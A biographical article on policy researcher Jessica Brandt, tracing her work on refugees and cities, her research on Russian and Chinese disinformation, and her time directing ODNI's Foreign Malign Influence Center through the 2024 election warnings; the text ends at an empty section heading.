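# Jessica Brandt: a career from the Alliance for Securing Democracy to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence

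## Education and early posts, 2006–2019

Jessica Brandt is an American policy researcher who studies how governments manipulate information in other countries and how artificial intelligence changes this. From 2023 to 2025 she was the first director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The center belonged to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. She is now a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a membership organisation and think tank. She spent most of her career before government at think tanks, where for much of that time she worked on other subjects, mainly refugees and the role of cities in migration policy.

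The list below gives her posts, with dates from her 2021 CV (Brookings' *Jessica Brandt*), the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Welcomes Jessica Brandt and Michael Werz as Senior Fellows*, and a 2026 Council interview (*How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy*).

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2006–09 | National Program and Outreach team, CFR |
| Between 2009 and 2013 | Director of foreign relations, Geneva Accord, Tel Aviv |
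| 2013–17 | Special adviser to the president, Brookings Institution |
| 2015–19 | Fellow, Foreign Policy program, Brookings Institution |
| 2019–21 | Head of policy and research, Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD); senior fellow, German Marshall Fund |
| 2021–23 | Policy director, AI and Emerging Technology Initiative, and fellow, Foreign Policy program, Brookings Institution |
| 2023–25 | Director, Foreign Malign Influence Center, ODNI |
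| Since 2025 | Senior fellow for technology and national security, CFR |

She is also an adjunct professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Jessica Brandt*. The CV omits the post in Tel Aviv, which comes from *Jessica Brandt*, a biography by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Her biographies sometimes differ on titles. CNAS, for example, calls her a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, while the CV lists her as a "senior fellow". The table follows the CV where the two conflict.

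### Two definitions of foreign malign influence

"Foreign malign influence", the phrase in the center's name, has two official meanings in the United States. One is in 50 U.S.C. § 3059, the law that establishes the center, and the full text is in PolicyRisk's *§3059 Foreign Malign Influence Center*. The law defines the phrase as any hostile effort to influence public opinion within the United States, or the policies and activities of federal, state or local government, including elections. The effort can be overt or covert, and must be made by the government of a "covered foreign country" or by others acting at its direction, on its behalf or with its substantial support. The law names Russia, Iran, North Korea and China as covered countries, and the center's director can add others. Brandt held that power while she ran the center.

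ODNI has used different wording. *What We Do*, a page on the Foreign Malign Influence Center's archived website, defines foreign malign influence as "subversive, undeclared, coercive, or criminal activities" that a foreign state, a non-state group or a proxy for either carries out to sway attitudes or behaviour in another nation for its own benefit. The center's *FMI Primer* (2024) explains the four adjectives. An activity is subversive if the actor intends to undermine the United States, its institutions or the will of its people, and undeclared if the actor intends to hide a foreign country's involvement. It is coercive if it pressures people or groups in the United States to favour a foreign country, and criminal if it breaks US law. An activity needs only one of these traits, but the actor must also want to divide Americans, weaken their confidence in democratic institutions or turn US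 policy to its own advantage. The definition excludes ordinary diplomacy, trade agreements and cultural events.

In practice, the definitions differ partly in who counts. The statute requires a government behind the effort, either one of the four or a later addition. ODNI's version covers every foreign government, as well as criminal and terrorist groups. A criminal gang that ran fake American accounts purely for its own ends would therefore meet ODNI's definition but not the statutory one. The definitions also differ in geography, since the statute concerns influence on the United States alone, while the website refers to "another nation". The primer, written for Americans, narrows this to the United States again.

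The definitions also use different kinds of test. Congress based its test on hostility, which it did not define. ODNI's main test is the method used, which gives an analyst something more concrete to look for, such as a concealed sponsor, a threat or a broken law. The exception is the term "subversive", which depends on intent and can cover even openly labelled propaganda. The two definitions are therefore closer on overt influence than they first appear. Neither depends on whether the message is true, and the primer is explicit that the center does not judge this. The Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024) used the statutory definition to describe the center to members of Congress.

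### From advocacy to policy research

Brandt earned a BA in international relations from Johns Hopkins University in 2006, with a concentration in conflict and security studies. Before her first job, she interned at an advocacy organisation at the United Nations. In the 2026 interview, she told the Council on Foreign Relations that she loved the work but came away thinking somebody else should do it. In her view, advocacy groups sometimes have to argue for a maximalist position, which is useful because it makes room for others to act. She was more interested in weighing trade-offs and finding a way through them, so she looked for a job closer to policy.

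Brandt worked on the National Program and Outreach team at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which was then starting a series of programs for people outside the usual foreign policy audience. She worked with religious leaders, academics, and state and local officials. Ten years later she was writing policy papers for mayors, and in 2026 she still named state and local officials as a constituency she cares a great deal about.

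She next worked in Tel Aviv as director of foreign relations for the Geneva Accord, the organisation that promotes an unofficial Israeli-Palestinian peace agreement drafted in 2003. In the interview she described working in her twenties for a joint Israeli-Palestinian organisation, which she did not name but which is presumably the same one. She concluded from the experience that civil society organisations can accomplish a good deal, but that only governments can take some difficult decisions. The second conclusion, she said, led her to study for a master's in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and made her want to work in government eventually. She completed the degree in 2013 and entered government ten years later.

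### Brookings, 2013–2019

The Brookings Institution is a nonprofit research organisation in Washington. Its president in 2013 was Strobe Talbott, a former *Time* journalist and Russia specialist who had been deputy secretary of state under Bill Clinton. Brandt was his special adviser until 2017, and from 2015 she was also a fellow in the Foreign Policy program. She says Talbott showed her how a journalist approaches a foreign policy problem and taught her how organisations work.

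Sources differ on her title at Brookings. The podcast transcript *Understanding the global refugee crisis* (Brookings, 2017) lists her as an associate fellow and "Special Assistant to the President". Nine months later, the page for *Global Compact on Migration* (Brookings, 2017) lists her as a "fellow in Institutional Initiatives". Her CV lists "special adviser" and, for all of 2015–19, "fellow". A promotion during that period would explain most of the discrepancy.

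CNAS lists her research interests at the end of this period as international security, multilateral institutions such as the UN, and the geopolitical consequences of state fragility (a state's inability to govern its own territory). According to Election SOS's *Jessica Brandt*, a biography for journalists covering US elections, she also led "Democracy at Risk", an initiative that cut across Brookings' research programs.

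In December 2016, a month before Donald Trump took office, *Addressing the Syrian refugee crisis* (Brandt and McKenzie, 2016) set out what the new administration should do about the nearly 5 million Syrians who had fled to neighbouring countries. Brandt wrote it with Robert McKenzie, a colleague at Brookings. The paper argued that most of these refugees would not leave those countries soon, because major long-running refugee situations last 26 years on average and rich countries resettle less than 1 percent of the world's refugees. Most of the help therefore had to go to Turkey, Lebanon and Jordan, in the form of schooling and legal employment.

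Some 900,000 Syrian refugee children were out of school, mainly because their families needed the children's earnings, so getting them into classrooms meant letting their parents work. Turkey had opened its labour market to registered Syrians in January 2016, but refugees needed an employment contract before applying for a permit, and employers who profited from cheap illegal labour had little reason to offer one. Brandt and McKenzie wanted Washington to use its financial commitments to get Turkey to expand access to legal work, but admitted that the attempted coup of July 2016 had made such bargaining harder.

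They also wanted the United States to keep its target of 110,000 refugee admissions for fiscal year 2017. They knew that resettlement on that scale would barely reduce the total number of refugees. But they argued that it gave a way out to people who could not be safe in the region, such as survivors of torture, that it showed solidarity with European allies, and that Washington could not ask other countries to do more if it did less itself. In response to the objection that refugees were a terrorist threat, they noted that of almost 860,000 refugees resettled since the attacks of September 2001, courts had convicted three on terrorism-related charges, all for failed plots outside the United States.

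The analysis of work and schooling is the best part of the paper, because it identifies a specific obstacle and a way to remove it. Brandt and McKenzie set a much less realistic timetable, calling for every Syrian refugee child to have access to primary and secondary education by September 2017, nine months away. Their advice on resettlement had no visible effect on the new administration. In March 2017 Brandt appeared on the Brookings podcast to explain an executive order, then on hold, that would cut the year's refugee admissions to 50,000. She argued that neglecting the crisis would weaken the alliance with Europe and destabilise Syria's neighbours, which made it a national security issue, "just not in the way it's been framed".

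Her other theme was the role of cities. UN member states agreed in 2016 to draw up two non-binding agreements, one on refugees and one on migration, and Brandt thought mayors should have a say in both. She, the International Rescue Committee (an aid organisation) and 100 Resilient Cities (a Rockefeller Foundation program) submitted recommendations to the UN refugee agency in *Engaging city leaders in the global compact process* (Brandt, 2017). *The Global Compact for Refugees* (Brandt and Earle, 2018) presented a fuller argument three months later.

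Brandt and her co-author Lucy Earle pointed out that about 60 percent of refugees live in towns and cities. Refugees who avoid camps often lose the formal aid provided there, and many never register, so aid agencies have trouble finding them. City officials know where housing, water and schools are under strain and which local employers and charities could help. Yet the UN refugee agency had not invited mayors in significant numbers to any of the five thematic consultations it held on the agreement in 2017. Brandt and Earle asked the agency to get mayors' comments on the draft due the following month and then set up a permanent channel for consulting them. They also wanted cities to be able to receive aid money, and the agency to advise any city that asked, whether or not the national government was involved.

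The last proposal was the most contentious. In *Implementing the Global Compact for Migration*, a brief on the companion agreement, Brandt (2018) acknowledged that many national governments resisted a formal role for cities, probably in part because they feared that cities would go further than they would. The United States had left the migration talks in December 2017. Brandt advised mayors not to wait for permission, to choose three of the agreement's 23 objectives and make pledges on those, and not to let the process become "a sinkhole for their efforts". The refugee agency had responded positively to the 2017 recommendations, which informed one agenda item at its last consultation that November, a modest but real result for a think tank working on a UN negotiation.

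### Fellowships and memberships

Brandt gained several affiliations in these years, mostly with networks for people in the early or middle part of a foreign policy career. They reflect her standing among her peers more than her research.

- Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research center at the Kennedy School, where she was an International and Global Affairs fellow. The CV lists this under awards and gives no year.
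- CFR term membership, 2014–20. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Stephen M. Kellen Term Member Program* offers people aged 30 to 36 a fixed five-year membership with its own events and study trips. The CV's dates run slightly longer than five years.
- The Shawn Brimley Next Generation National Security Fellowship, 2019, a part-time leadership program that lasts a year. CNAS (2019) chose 24 fellows from more than 260 applicants for her class. Some biographies leave out Brimley's name, which CNAS added in June 2018 in memory of one of its founding members.
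- The David Rockefeller fellowship of the Trilateral Commission, a forum for leaders from Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region. The fellowship lasts three years, going by Harvard SEAS's *Computer science alum Cohler named Rockefeller Fellow*. Brandt held it by October 2018 and is one of 15 North American fellows in the Trilateral Commission's *Membership in January 2020* (2020).
- The advisory council of the American Ditchley Foundation, the US partner of a British foundation that hosts conferences on international affairs at a country house in Oxfordshire.

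### The turn to Russia

Little in the refugee papers points to foreign influence, the field Brandt moved into in 2019. But when the CFR interviewer suggested in 2026 that the move had been a pivot, she disagreed. She said that Talbott was "a Russia hand" and that while working for him she had watched Russia's use of "hybrid and gray zone tactics" through 2014, 2015 and 2016. In those years Russia annexed Crimea and then interfered in the US presidential election. Hybrid and gray zone tactics are hostile measures short of open war, such as disinformation, hacking and covert funding. She described the job at ASD as a chance to work directly on a problem she had been following for some time.

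This is a recollection from about ten years later, and in the written record the change comes rather late. In the author's note on her October 2018 migration brief, the focus of her recent work was still migration and displacement. The earliest article on foreign interference in her 2021 CV is a March 28, 2019, Axios piece on Russian election meddling. The CV lists only selected recent publications, so there may have been earlier ones, and "Democracy at Risk" could well have led her from one subject to the other. It seems most likely that she became interested in Russia's methods while working for Talbott and made them her research subject only around the time she left Brookings. CNAS still listed her at Brookings on January 30, 2019, and by the end of the year she was head of policy and research at ASD.

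## Research on information manipulation at the Alliance for Securing Democracy and Brookings, 2019–2023

The German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, founded the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) in 2017, the year after Russia interfered in the US presidential election. ASD studies how authoritarian governments interfere in democracies and proposes countermeasures. When Brandt worked there, it ran Hamilton 2.0, a public dashboard that tracked what Russian, Chinese and Iranian officials and state media posted online. As head of policy and research until 2021, she published on disinformation, election security and foreign money in political campaigns.

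### The 2020 task force report

In mid-2020 ASD brought together 30 national security and foreign policy specialists to devise a strategy for competing with autocracies by non-military means. The co-chairs were Eric Edelman, an under secretary of defense in the George W. Bush administration, and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA who became director of national intelligence three months after the group's report came out. According to an ASD press release, the members included a serving congressman from each party and Jake Sullivan, later Joe Biden's national security adviser.

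The Alliance for Securing Democracy published the result, *Linking Values and Strategy*, in October 2020. It reflected the group's general consensus, though not every member agreed with every point. An Alliance event page lists four authors in alphabetical order: Brandt, Zack Cooper, Bradley Hanlon and Laura Rosenberger.

The report divided the competition into politics, economics, technology and information, and made much the same argument about each. Openness helps autocrats in the short term by giving them a way in, for example through weak US laws on financial transparency, but it helps democracies in the long term because their governments can adapt to what citizens want. It therefore recommended that the United States repair its weaknesses at home and pick contests that suit it, such as exposing corruption abroad. The 24 recommendations ranged from paper-based voting systems to export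 controls and a universal national service program, too wide a range for a new administration to know where to start.

In a recommendation that bears directly on Brandt's later career, the task force called for streamlining jurisdiction and improving oversight and coordination "by establishing a Foreign Malign Influence Center" and by creating a congressional committee on technology and online platforms. Congress had already authorised such a center in December 2019, but ODNI had not yet opened it, so on this point the task force was in effect asking the executive branch to carry out an existing law.

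### Russia, COVID-19 and the 2020 election

*Leaks, Lies, and Altered Tape*, which Brandt and Amber Frankland wrote for the Alliance for Securing Democracy shortly before the 2020 election, warned officials not to prepare for a repeat of 2016. It drew mostly on influence operations that journalists, companies and other researchers had already exposed, and found four tactics in them:

- Working through local people. Before Madagascar's 2018 presidential election, more than 30 Russian agents in the country published a newspaper in the local language, hired students to write for it and paid young people to attend rallies.
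- Claiming a success that never happened, which a Facebook official called "perception hacking". On the day of the 2018 US midterms, a website posing as the Internet Research Agency, Russia's best-known operator of fake accounts, published supposed results for every Senate race. It failed to attract press coverage.
- Targeting a few influential people. In an operation that researchers named Secondary Infektion, one set of fake accounts posted a forged story, a second expanded it in several languages, and a third brought it to journalists' attention.
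- Hiding where a story comes from. Maffick Media, a Berlin company that made videos for young English speakers, belonged mostly to a subsidiary of the Russian state broadcaster RT. Its social media accounts did not say so until Facebook suspended several pages.

Brandt and Frankland concluded that Russia was moving from mass-produced posts to smaller operations that were harder to detect, and that military intelligence was probably running them. The evidence for a trend is suggestive at best. Many of the cases come from Africa, Ukraine and Britain, and exposed operations cannot show how common undiscovered ones are. The paper is better on how much officials should say about interference, a problem Brandt would face in government three years later. Saying too much can spread the idea that an election is compromised, but saying too little invites partisan leaks.

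Her other main subject was China. In spring 2020 she published three pieces on Chinese disinformation in under two months, including *The Kremlin's Disinformation Playbook Goes to Beijing*, written with Torrey Taussig. *Using the Truth to Tell a Lie* (2021), written with her ASD colleague Bret Schafer, dealt with "mal-information" in Russian and Chinese messaging about COVID-19 vaccines. Mal-information is accurate information used to mislead or do harm, and it is hard to counter because a fact-checker can find nothing false in it.

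*Defending 2020* (2021), by Brandt and Bradley Hanlon, reviewed the election. Their team at the Alliance for Securing Democracy collected more than 200 steps that government, companies and civil society groups took against foreign interference between the Iowa caucuses of February 2020 and Biden's inauguration. Coordination between federal and local officials had improved greatly, but 7,000 election jurisdictions had not yet joined the main network for sharing information on cyber threats. Social media companies still had no good answer to two problems that *Leaks, Lies, and Altered Tape* had called "nightmare scenarios". One was a suspected leak of hacked material, because companies had to act before anyone could establish who was behind it. The other was influence operations that worked through real Americans, whose speech the Constitution protects.

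A catalogue like this records what people did but cannot show which steps prevented anything, so the verdicts on what worked are largely the authors' judgement. Their most pointed finding was that President Trump and his allies had undermined confidence in the election, and so done foreign governments' work for them, and that existing safeguards depended on good faith at the top. They recommended studying a Canadian model in which senior civil servants decide whether to disclose foreign interference. The center that Brandt later ran had no such protection, because it was part of an office headed by a political appointee.

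### The Hamilton 68 dispute

The best-known criticism of ASD concerns Hamilton 68, an earlier dashboard that followed some 600 Twitter accounts. In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails about it and, as InfluenceWatch recounts, called it a "scam". Soave's *Twitter Files* (2023) reported that Twitter employees had known the list of supposed Russian bots was wrong. ASD replied in a *Fact Sheet* that the accounts were linked "wittingly or unwittingly" to Russian influence activities, and that the reporting ignored its published methodology. In Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*, Taibbi called the reply "embarrassing" and asked what could justify linking Americans such as the conservative writer David Horowitz to Russia. The word "unwittingly" weakens ASD's defence because it could cover Americans who merely shared the same stories, which few people who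 saw the dashboard would have guessed. Brandt did not build Hamilton 68. ASD launched it in August 2017 and closed it in December 2018 (*Fact Sheet*), before she arrived. One can still complain that her writing passes over the affair, and no title in her June 2023 CV refers to it. Her own research used Hamilton 2.0, which largely avoids the problem by tracking official and state-backed accounts.

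### Brookings, 2021–2023

Brandt returned to Brookings in 2021 as policy director of the AI and Emerging Technology Initiative, a cross-program effort on the governance of new technologies. Her research there largely continued her work at the Alliance for Securing Democracy. Her profiles at both institutions list foreign interference and disinformation among her interests. The Alliance profile also lists "techno-authoritarianism", while the Brookings profile includes digital authoritarianism (governments' use of technology to watch, control or manipulate people) and the effects of emerging technologies on democracies. She also continued to write with Schafer. Her method changed, however, as she and Valerie Wirtschafter, a data analyst at the initiative, began to build their own datasets.

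### The case against copying autocrats

In late 2020 Facebook revealed that French and Russian trolls had been arguing with each other online while competing for influence in several African countries. The French accounts posed as locals. Brandt (2021) used the case in *How Democracies Can Win an Information Contest Without Undercutting Their Values* to argue that democracies should never spread falsehoods or use fake identities to sway a debate abroad.

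Her main reason was that democracies, unlike autocracies, need citizens to believe that the truth is knowable. A democracy caught lying abroad loses trust at home and appeal elsewhere, and the cynicism that follows hurts it more than it hurts its rivals. It is also competing in an area where Russia and China are stronger, because almost nothing restrains them from lying. She wrote that France could have exposed the Russian accounts and helped African governments resist them.

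Brandt objected to deception but not to secrecy, and she approved of cyber operations such as the one in which the US military reportedly took the Internet Research Agency offline in 2018. She acknowledged that the United States had often deceived people, but argued that reforms in the 1970s had curbed the practice. A harder objection to her position is that truthful messages may not prevail over false ones. Brandt conceded that debunking works only partly and can even entrench false beliefs, and she advised governments to talk about autocrats' corruption and democracy's strengths instead of rebutting lies. She cited no evidence that such messages persuade people any better, and she did not try to measure the long-term costs of deception that, in her view, outweigh its benefits.

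### Search results and podcasts

The largest study from her Brookings years, *Winning the Web* (Brandt, Schafer and colleagues, 2022), was a joint project with ASD. The researchers collected the top results for 12 search terms on five services every day from November 2021 to February 2022. Seven terms concerned Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has interned Uyghurs on a mass scale, and five concerned COVID-19. Of the 70,042 results, 11,191 (16 percent) came from outlets and accounts that Hamilton 2.0 listed as Chinese state media.

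| Service | Results collected | Share from Chinese state media |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 14,160 | 25% |
| Google News | 14,310 | 25% |
| Bing News | 12,477 | 18% |
| Google Search | 13,255 | 8% |
| Bing Search | 15,840 | 5% |

The overall figure is weak evidence about search in general, because the team chose terms that mattered to Beijing, including propaganda phrases such as "Xinjiang debunked". The plain word "Xinjiang" is a better test, and it returned state media among the top results on 106 of 120 days in news searches and on 118 days on YouTube. "Uyghur" returned state media in news searches on only 10 days.

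COVID-19 terms returned about a third as many state media results per day as Xinjiang terms. One exception was "Fort Detrick", the name of a US Army research site in Maryland. Chinese officials had promoted a theory that the virus came from there, and a state media video was the first YouTube result for the term on 102 of 120 days. Brandt and her colleagues thought that news searches favoured fresh content, which state media supply constantly, while ordinary web searches were vulnerable when few reliable pages existed. They also found 19 outlets that reprinted Chinese state articles word for word, and counting these reprints would have raised the state media total by nearly 10 percent. One of them, in the *Helsinki Times*, appeared on 119 days.

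The study measured what people could see in search results, not what they read or believed. One video about Fort Detrick ranked first 78 times but had fewer than 27,000 views. The subtitle describes Beijing as "exploiting" search results, but the data can be explained without any manipulation. Schafer gave a simpler explanation in the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *China excels in Google rankings on Xinjiang and Covid-19 searches*. He said that Chinese state media publish on Xinjiang every day and Western media do not. If he was right, more reporting would help at least as much as the labels on state media that the study recommended to search companies.

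A smaller project, the Brookings Institution's *Popular podcasters spread Russian disinformation about Ukraine biolabs* (2022), examined podcast coverage of a Russian claim that the United States was funding biological weapons in Ukraine. Washington had in fact funded Ukrainian laboratories that worked on preventing the spread of dangerous pathogens. Brandt, Wirtschafter and Adya Danaditya chose popular political podcasts from Apple's rankings and recommendations, and transcribed episodes from March 8 to 18, 2022, whose descriptions mentioned biolabs or bioweapons. Thirty episodes from 13 shows repeated the claim, and 27 of those episodes endorsed it. Steve Bannon's and Charlie Kirk's shows each covered it five times.

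The sample included only episodes already known to discuss the subject, from the ten days when it was most prominent, so it could not show how receptive podcasters were to Russian messages in general. A 2023 follow-up by the two institutions examined 1,885 episodes from the first year of the war for four pro-Kremlin claims, including the one about biolabs (the Brookings Institution's *Echoes across the airwaves* explains the coding). It found that podcasters rarely endorsed the claims. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *How Kremlin narratives about Ukraine spread or don't on U.S. political podcasts* reports that those who did repeat them mostly did so because the claims suited domestic culture-war arguments. The story examined in the first study now appears to have been unusually successful.

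### How much of the work was about AI

Very little of Brandt's research was about AI at first. The CV that the Brookings Institution posted in June 2023 lists 25 selected publications from her time there, and only one, *Succeeding in the AI competition with China* (2022), has AI in its title. She wrote it with four co-authors.

That November, she discussed the subject more fully in *Elections and Democracy*, a statement to a Senate forum on AI (Brandt, 2023). She thought generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, was more likely to worsen existing threats than to create new ones. She doubted that anyone needed it to give voters false polling instructions by phone, since a simple recording would probably work. She saw more novelty in automated callers that could hold a conversation with a voter, because rival candidates could not answer arguments they never heard. People could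 also use AI to flood congressional offices with letters from fictitious constituents, or to vary the wording of propaganda enough to evade detection systems that look for repetition. It could also help China, which had at times misread foreign audiences, test messages before using them.

Her last concern was the "liar's dividend," meaning that once people know convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Brandt said that any forecast was conjectural, and she did not estimate how likely or damaging any of these uses would be.

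### An information strategy for the United States

Brandt had given her fullest account of what Washington should do on May 3, 2023, in written testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The Global Information Wars*. Her argument ran as follows:

1. The United States is in a lasting competition with autocracies, and information may be the most consequential part of it in the coming decades.
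2. An open society has the advantage in the long term but is vulnerable in the short term. Russia and China use Western platforms abroad while largely banning them at home, and they benefit when people stop believing in objective truth.
3. Democracies cannot adopt these methods without becoming more like their rivals, and rebutting every accusation prolongs the conversation on the rival's terms.
4. Washington should therefore take the initiative with true information about the corruption and repression of autocracies. The audiences are people who live under them and people in countries where democracy is weak.
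5. It should support independent journalism and free access to information abroad, because autocrats depend on controlling both.
6. It should also use its strengths in other areas, including cyber operations, economic penalties and alliances.

She applied this to the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America (VOA) and other government-funded broadcasters. Her most specific proposal was to spend more on Latin America, where RT's Spanish service had more Facebook followers than any other Spanish-language international broadcaster. VOA's Latin America division had a budget of just over $10 million, less than a quarter of what its East Asia division received, and none of VOA's 12 overseas bureaus was in the region. She also suggested using AI to translate the agency's best material cheaply.

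The agency's own figures give mixed support to the claim that autocrats were pulling ahead. In written answers printed in *Senate Hearing 118-60*, its head, Amanda Bennett, reported that VOA reached a third of adults in Nigeria each week, while RT reached only 1 percent. But much of VOA's audience there heard its programs on local stations and did not always know they were VOA's. Among people who recognised the broadcaster, Russian and Chinese outlets did as well as or better than American ones in many countries. Brandt's concern was therefore reasonable, though follower counts were a poor way to demonstrate it.

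The strategy is weakest in its messaging. It depends on exposing corruption and repression, but later in the same testimony Brandt warned that American talk of human rights and corruption may appeal mainly to elites or look hypocritical. She recommended themes such as innovation, science and free expression instead. The United States could use one message about autocracies and another about itself, but Brandt did not explain how the two fit together or offer evidence that either changes minds.

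## Director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, 2023–2025

Brandt, who had previously advised the government, joined it in late 2023 as the first full director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center. An acting director had run the center until then. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress created the center on December 20, 2019, and the DNI opened it on September 23, 2022. The Record's *ODNI appoints new election security leader ahead of presidential race* incorrectly dates it to 2021, and The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* incorrectly says Congress created it in 2022.

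The delay seems to have been bureaucratic. Former officials told Federal News Network that they knew of no attempt by the Trump White House to stop the center. ODNI leaders could not agree on how to structure it, or on whether it needed an office at all. The law originally called it the Foreign Malign Influence Response Center, but Congress removed "Response" in December 2022, according to the statute's notes on CounselStack. The shorter name suits it better, because the center analysed and warned but left action to other agencies.

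### Structure and appointment

The law requires the center to bring together and analyse all US intelligence on foreign malign influence, and to give Congress and federal policymakers assessments and warnings. Three groups did this work. Mission Management looked for gaps in the intelligence agencies' collection, Analytic Integration wrote the warnings and assessments, and Partner Engagement dealt with other agencies, companies and civil society. The center also housed the election threats executive, a post dating from 2019 that coordinates the agencies' work on elections. A career official held that post while serving as Brandt's deputy.

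In March 2024 the center had about a dozen staff, The Record reported, which is very few for what is by statute the government's "primary organization" on foreign malign influence. It relied on other agencies for intelligence and for any action based on it. Congress did not intend the center to be permanent, and the DNI may close it on December 31, 2028, after assuring Congress that other intelligence offices can and will take over its functions.

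Brandt told the Council on Foreign Relations that the DNI, Avril Haines, called and asked if she wanted to lead the center. Haines had co-chaired the 2020 task force whose report Brandt helped write. Brandt also said that while at Brookings she was one of several people arguing that the government needed this capability, and that she was thrilled when Congress authorised and funded it. The dates do not quite fit, since Congress authorised the center more than a year before she returned to Brookings in 2021, but she could still have argued from there for funding and an opening date. Haines chose someone who already believed in the center and knew the field from public sources rather than from inside an intelligence agency.

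### How the government decides to issue a warning

The center led the notification process, through which officials warn the public, or privately warn the target, about an influence operation. The first Trump administration released the original version in November 2019 (CyberScoop, *U.S. officials release framework for notifying public of foreign interference in elections*), and the Biden administration kept the basic design. ODNI officials described the first step below to The Washington Times (2024), and the other steps come from ODNI's *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public*.

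1. An analyst at one of the 18 intelligence agencies flagged something suspicious, such as an intercepted message. The agencies' election security leads, all career officials, decided whether to nominate it for review.
2. ODNI convened a Credibility Assessment Group, in which experts from several agencies examined the intelligence. If it was weak, the process stopped there.
3. An Experts Group of senior officials from the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security considered whether to recommend a notification, and whether to make it public.
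4. If the group recommended a private notification, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security delivered it.
5. If the group recommended a public one, the DNI convened a Leaders Group of cabinet secretaries and agency heads. They decided whether to go ahead, what to say and which agency would say it.

In *Are We Ready?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, Brandt named five criteria: the intelligence had to be credible, specific and actionable, and the behaviour it described had to be foreign and malign. David Kirkpatrick, who wrote about the center for the *New Yorker*, listed "severe" instead of "actionable" on Fresh Air's *This agency is trying to protect elections from adversaries* (2024), and a report on The Cyber Post about a June 2024 briefing includes both. The difference matters because severity leaves the most room for judgement.

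Officials also considered whether publicity would help the adversary. Brandt explained that a government warning might draw attention to an operation that had reached hardly anyone. She and Amber Frankland had described this dilemma before the 2020 election. Private notification was one way around it, because officials could warn a candidate without publicizing the story.

The process took about a week on average, but officials could finish it within 24 hours. Senators had called it a "bureaucratic nightmare". An ODNI official replied at the June briefing that the agencies should act "thoughtfully and carefully" and not rush to judgement.

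A more serious concern is that career officials made the recommendation, but political appointees made the final decision on anything public. ODNI sources told Kirkpatrick that in the previous two years the leaders had never significantly changed the experts' recommendations. He still thought the system had gaps, because nothing prevented a DNI from giving television interviews on the same subject just before an election, as John Ratcliffe had done under Trump. The procedure also fell short of the Canadian model that Brandt had once recommended studying, in which civil servants make the decision themselves.

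### The Bucks County video

On October 24, 2024, twelve days before the election, a video spread on social media that seemed to show a man in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, sorting mail-in ballots and tearing up those marked for Donald Trump but not those for Kamala Harris, according to WHYY's *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed*. Members of the public reported it, and local election officials and police debunked it within three hours (Fortune, 2024). The county's Republican Party also called it a fake. Researchers who follow Russian operations had already linked it to Russia.

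The next day, ODNI (2024), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their election systems, said in a joint statement that Russian actors had made and spread the video. They based this on "information available" to the intelligence agencies and on earlier Russian videos, and gave no further evidence.

By then voters could already find out that the video was false. The statement added an attribution backed by the government's authority. Brandt recalled on the podcast that policymakers constantly wanted to know whether a piece of media was real, while she thought it mattered more whether a foreign government was behind it and why. The publicity test was easy to pass because the video had already gone viral.

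It is less clear why officials picked this video out of the many fakes in circulation. When Kirkpatrick asked, they told him they went by the severity of the intelligence, not of the misinformation. That suggests they knew something about the operation that they did not publish. It also means the public could not infer from official silence that a video was harmless, or even that it was not Russian. A week later, the same three agencies attributed to Russia another video, in which supposed Haitian immigrants claimed to be voting illegally in Georgia.

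### What ODNI told the public in 2024

ODNI and its partners began regular press briefings in July 2024. According to DFRLab's *What to expect from foreign threat actors following the 2024 US election* (2024), ODNI promised public updates 100, 60, 30 and 15 days before the election. It added another at 45 days. The table combines the main findings on the three most active countries from ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024*, *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* and *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024*.

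| Country | Presidential race | Other races | Use of generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Favoured Trump | Promoted congressional candidates it expected to oppose aid to Ukraine | Text, images, audio and video, including content about prominent Americans |
| Iran | Favoured Harris | No efforts observed | Social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish |
| China | Stayed out | Targeted candidates of either party it saw as threatening its interests, especially over Taiwan | Fake news anchors and profile pictures, but not to affect election results |

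ODNI considered Russia the most active of the three. Russia worked partly through commercial firms, which made attribution harder, and through Americans who did not always know whom they were helping. Iran was trying harder than in earlier elections and had hacked Trump's campaign. ODNI believed China saw Washington as largely hostile whichever party was in power. ODNI repeatedly said that it had seen no foreign attempt to interfere with the voting itself, and that nobody could do so on a scale that would change a federal result without being detected.

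The warnings became more urgent in October, when ODNI released a redacted version of *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024*, an assessment dated October 8 of what foreign governments might do after the polls closed. It reported, for example, that a unit of Russian military intelligence had tried in January to recruit an American, probably without revealing its identity, to organise protests. On October 21, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* added that some Russian efforts aimed to incite violence regardless of who won.

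In mid-September, the agencies reported that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects" of influence operations, but that they had not seen it "revolutionize" them. Russia produced the most AI content about the election, although not all of it spread widely. The risk depended on whether foreign governments could get around the restrictions built into many AI tools without being noticed, build advanced models of their own, and get the results to the right audience. Russia also still used simpler methods, such as staging a video in which a woman falsely claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run, and altering recordings of Harris's speeches.

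This finding agrees with Brandt's 2023 forecast to the Senate forum that AI would mainly worsen existing threats. However, it was a joint judgement of the intelligence agencies and applied only to the tools and operations they had seen by September 2024. The center's own primer for voters, published the following month, similarly called AI an "accelerant".

### Checking suspected fakes

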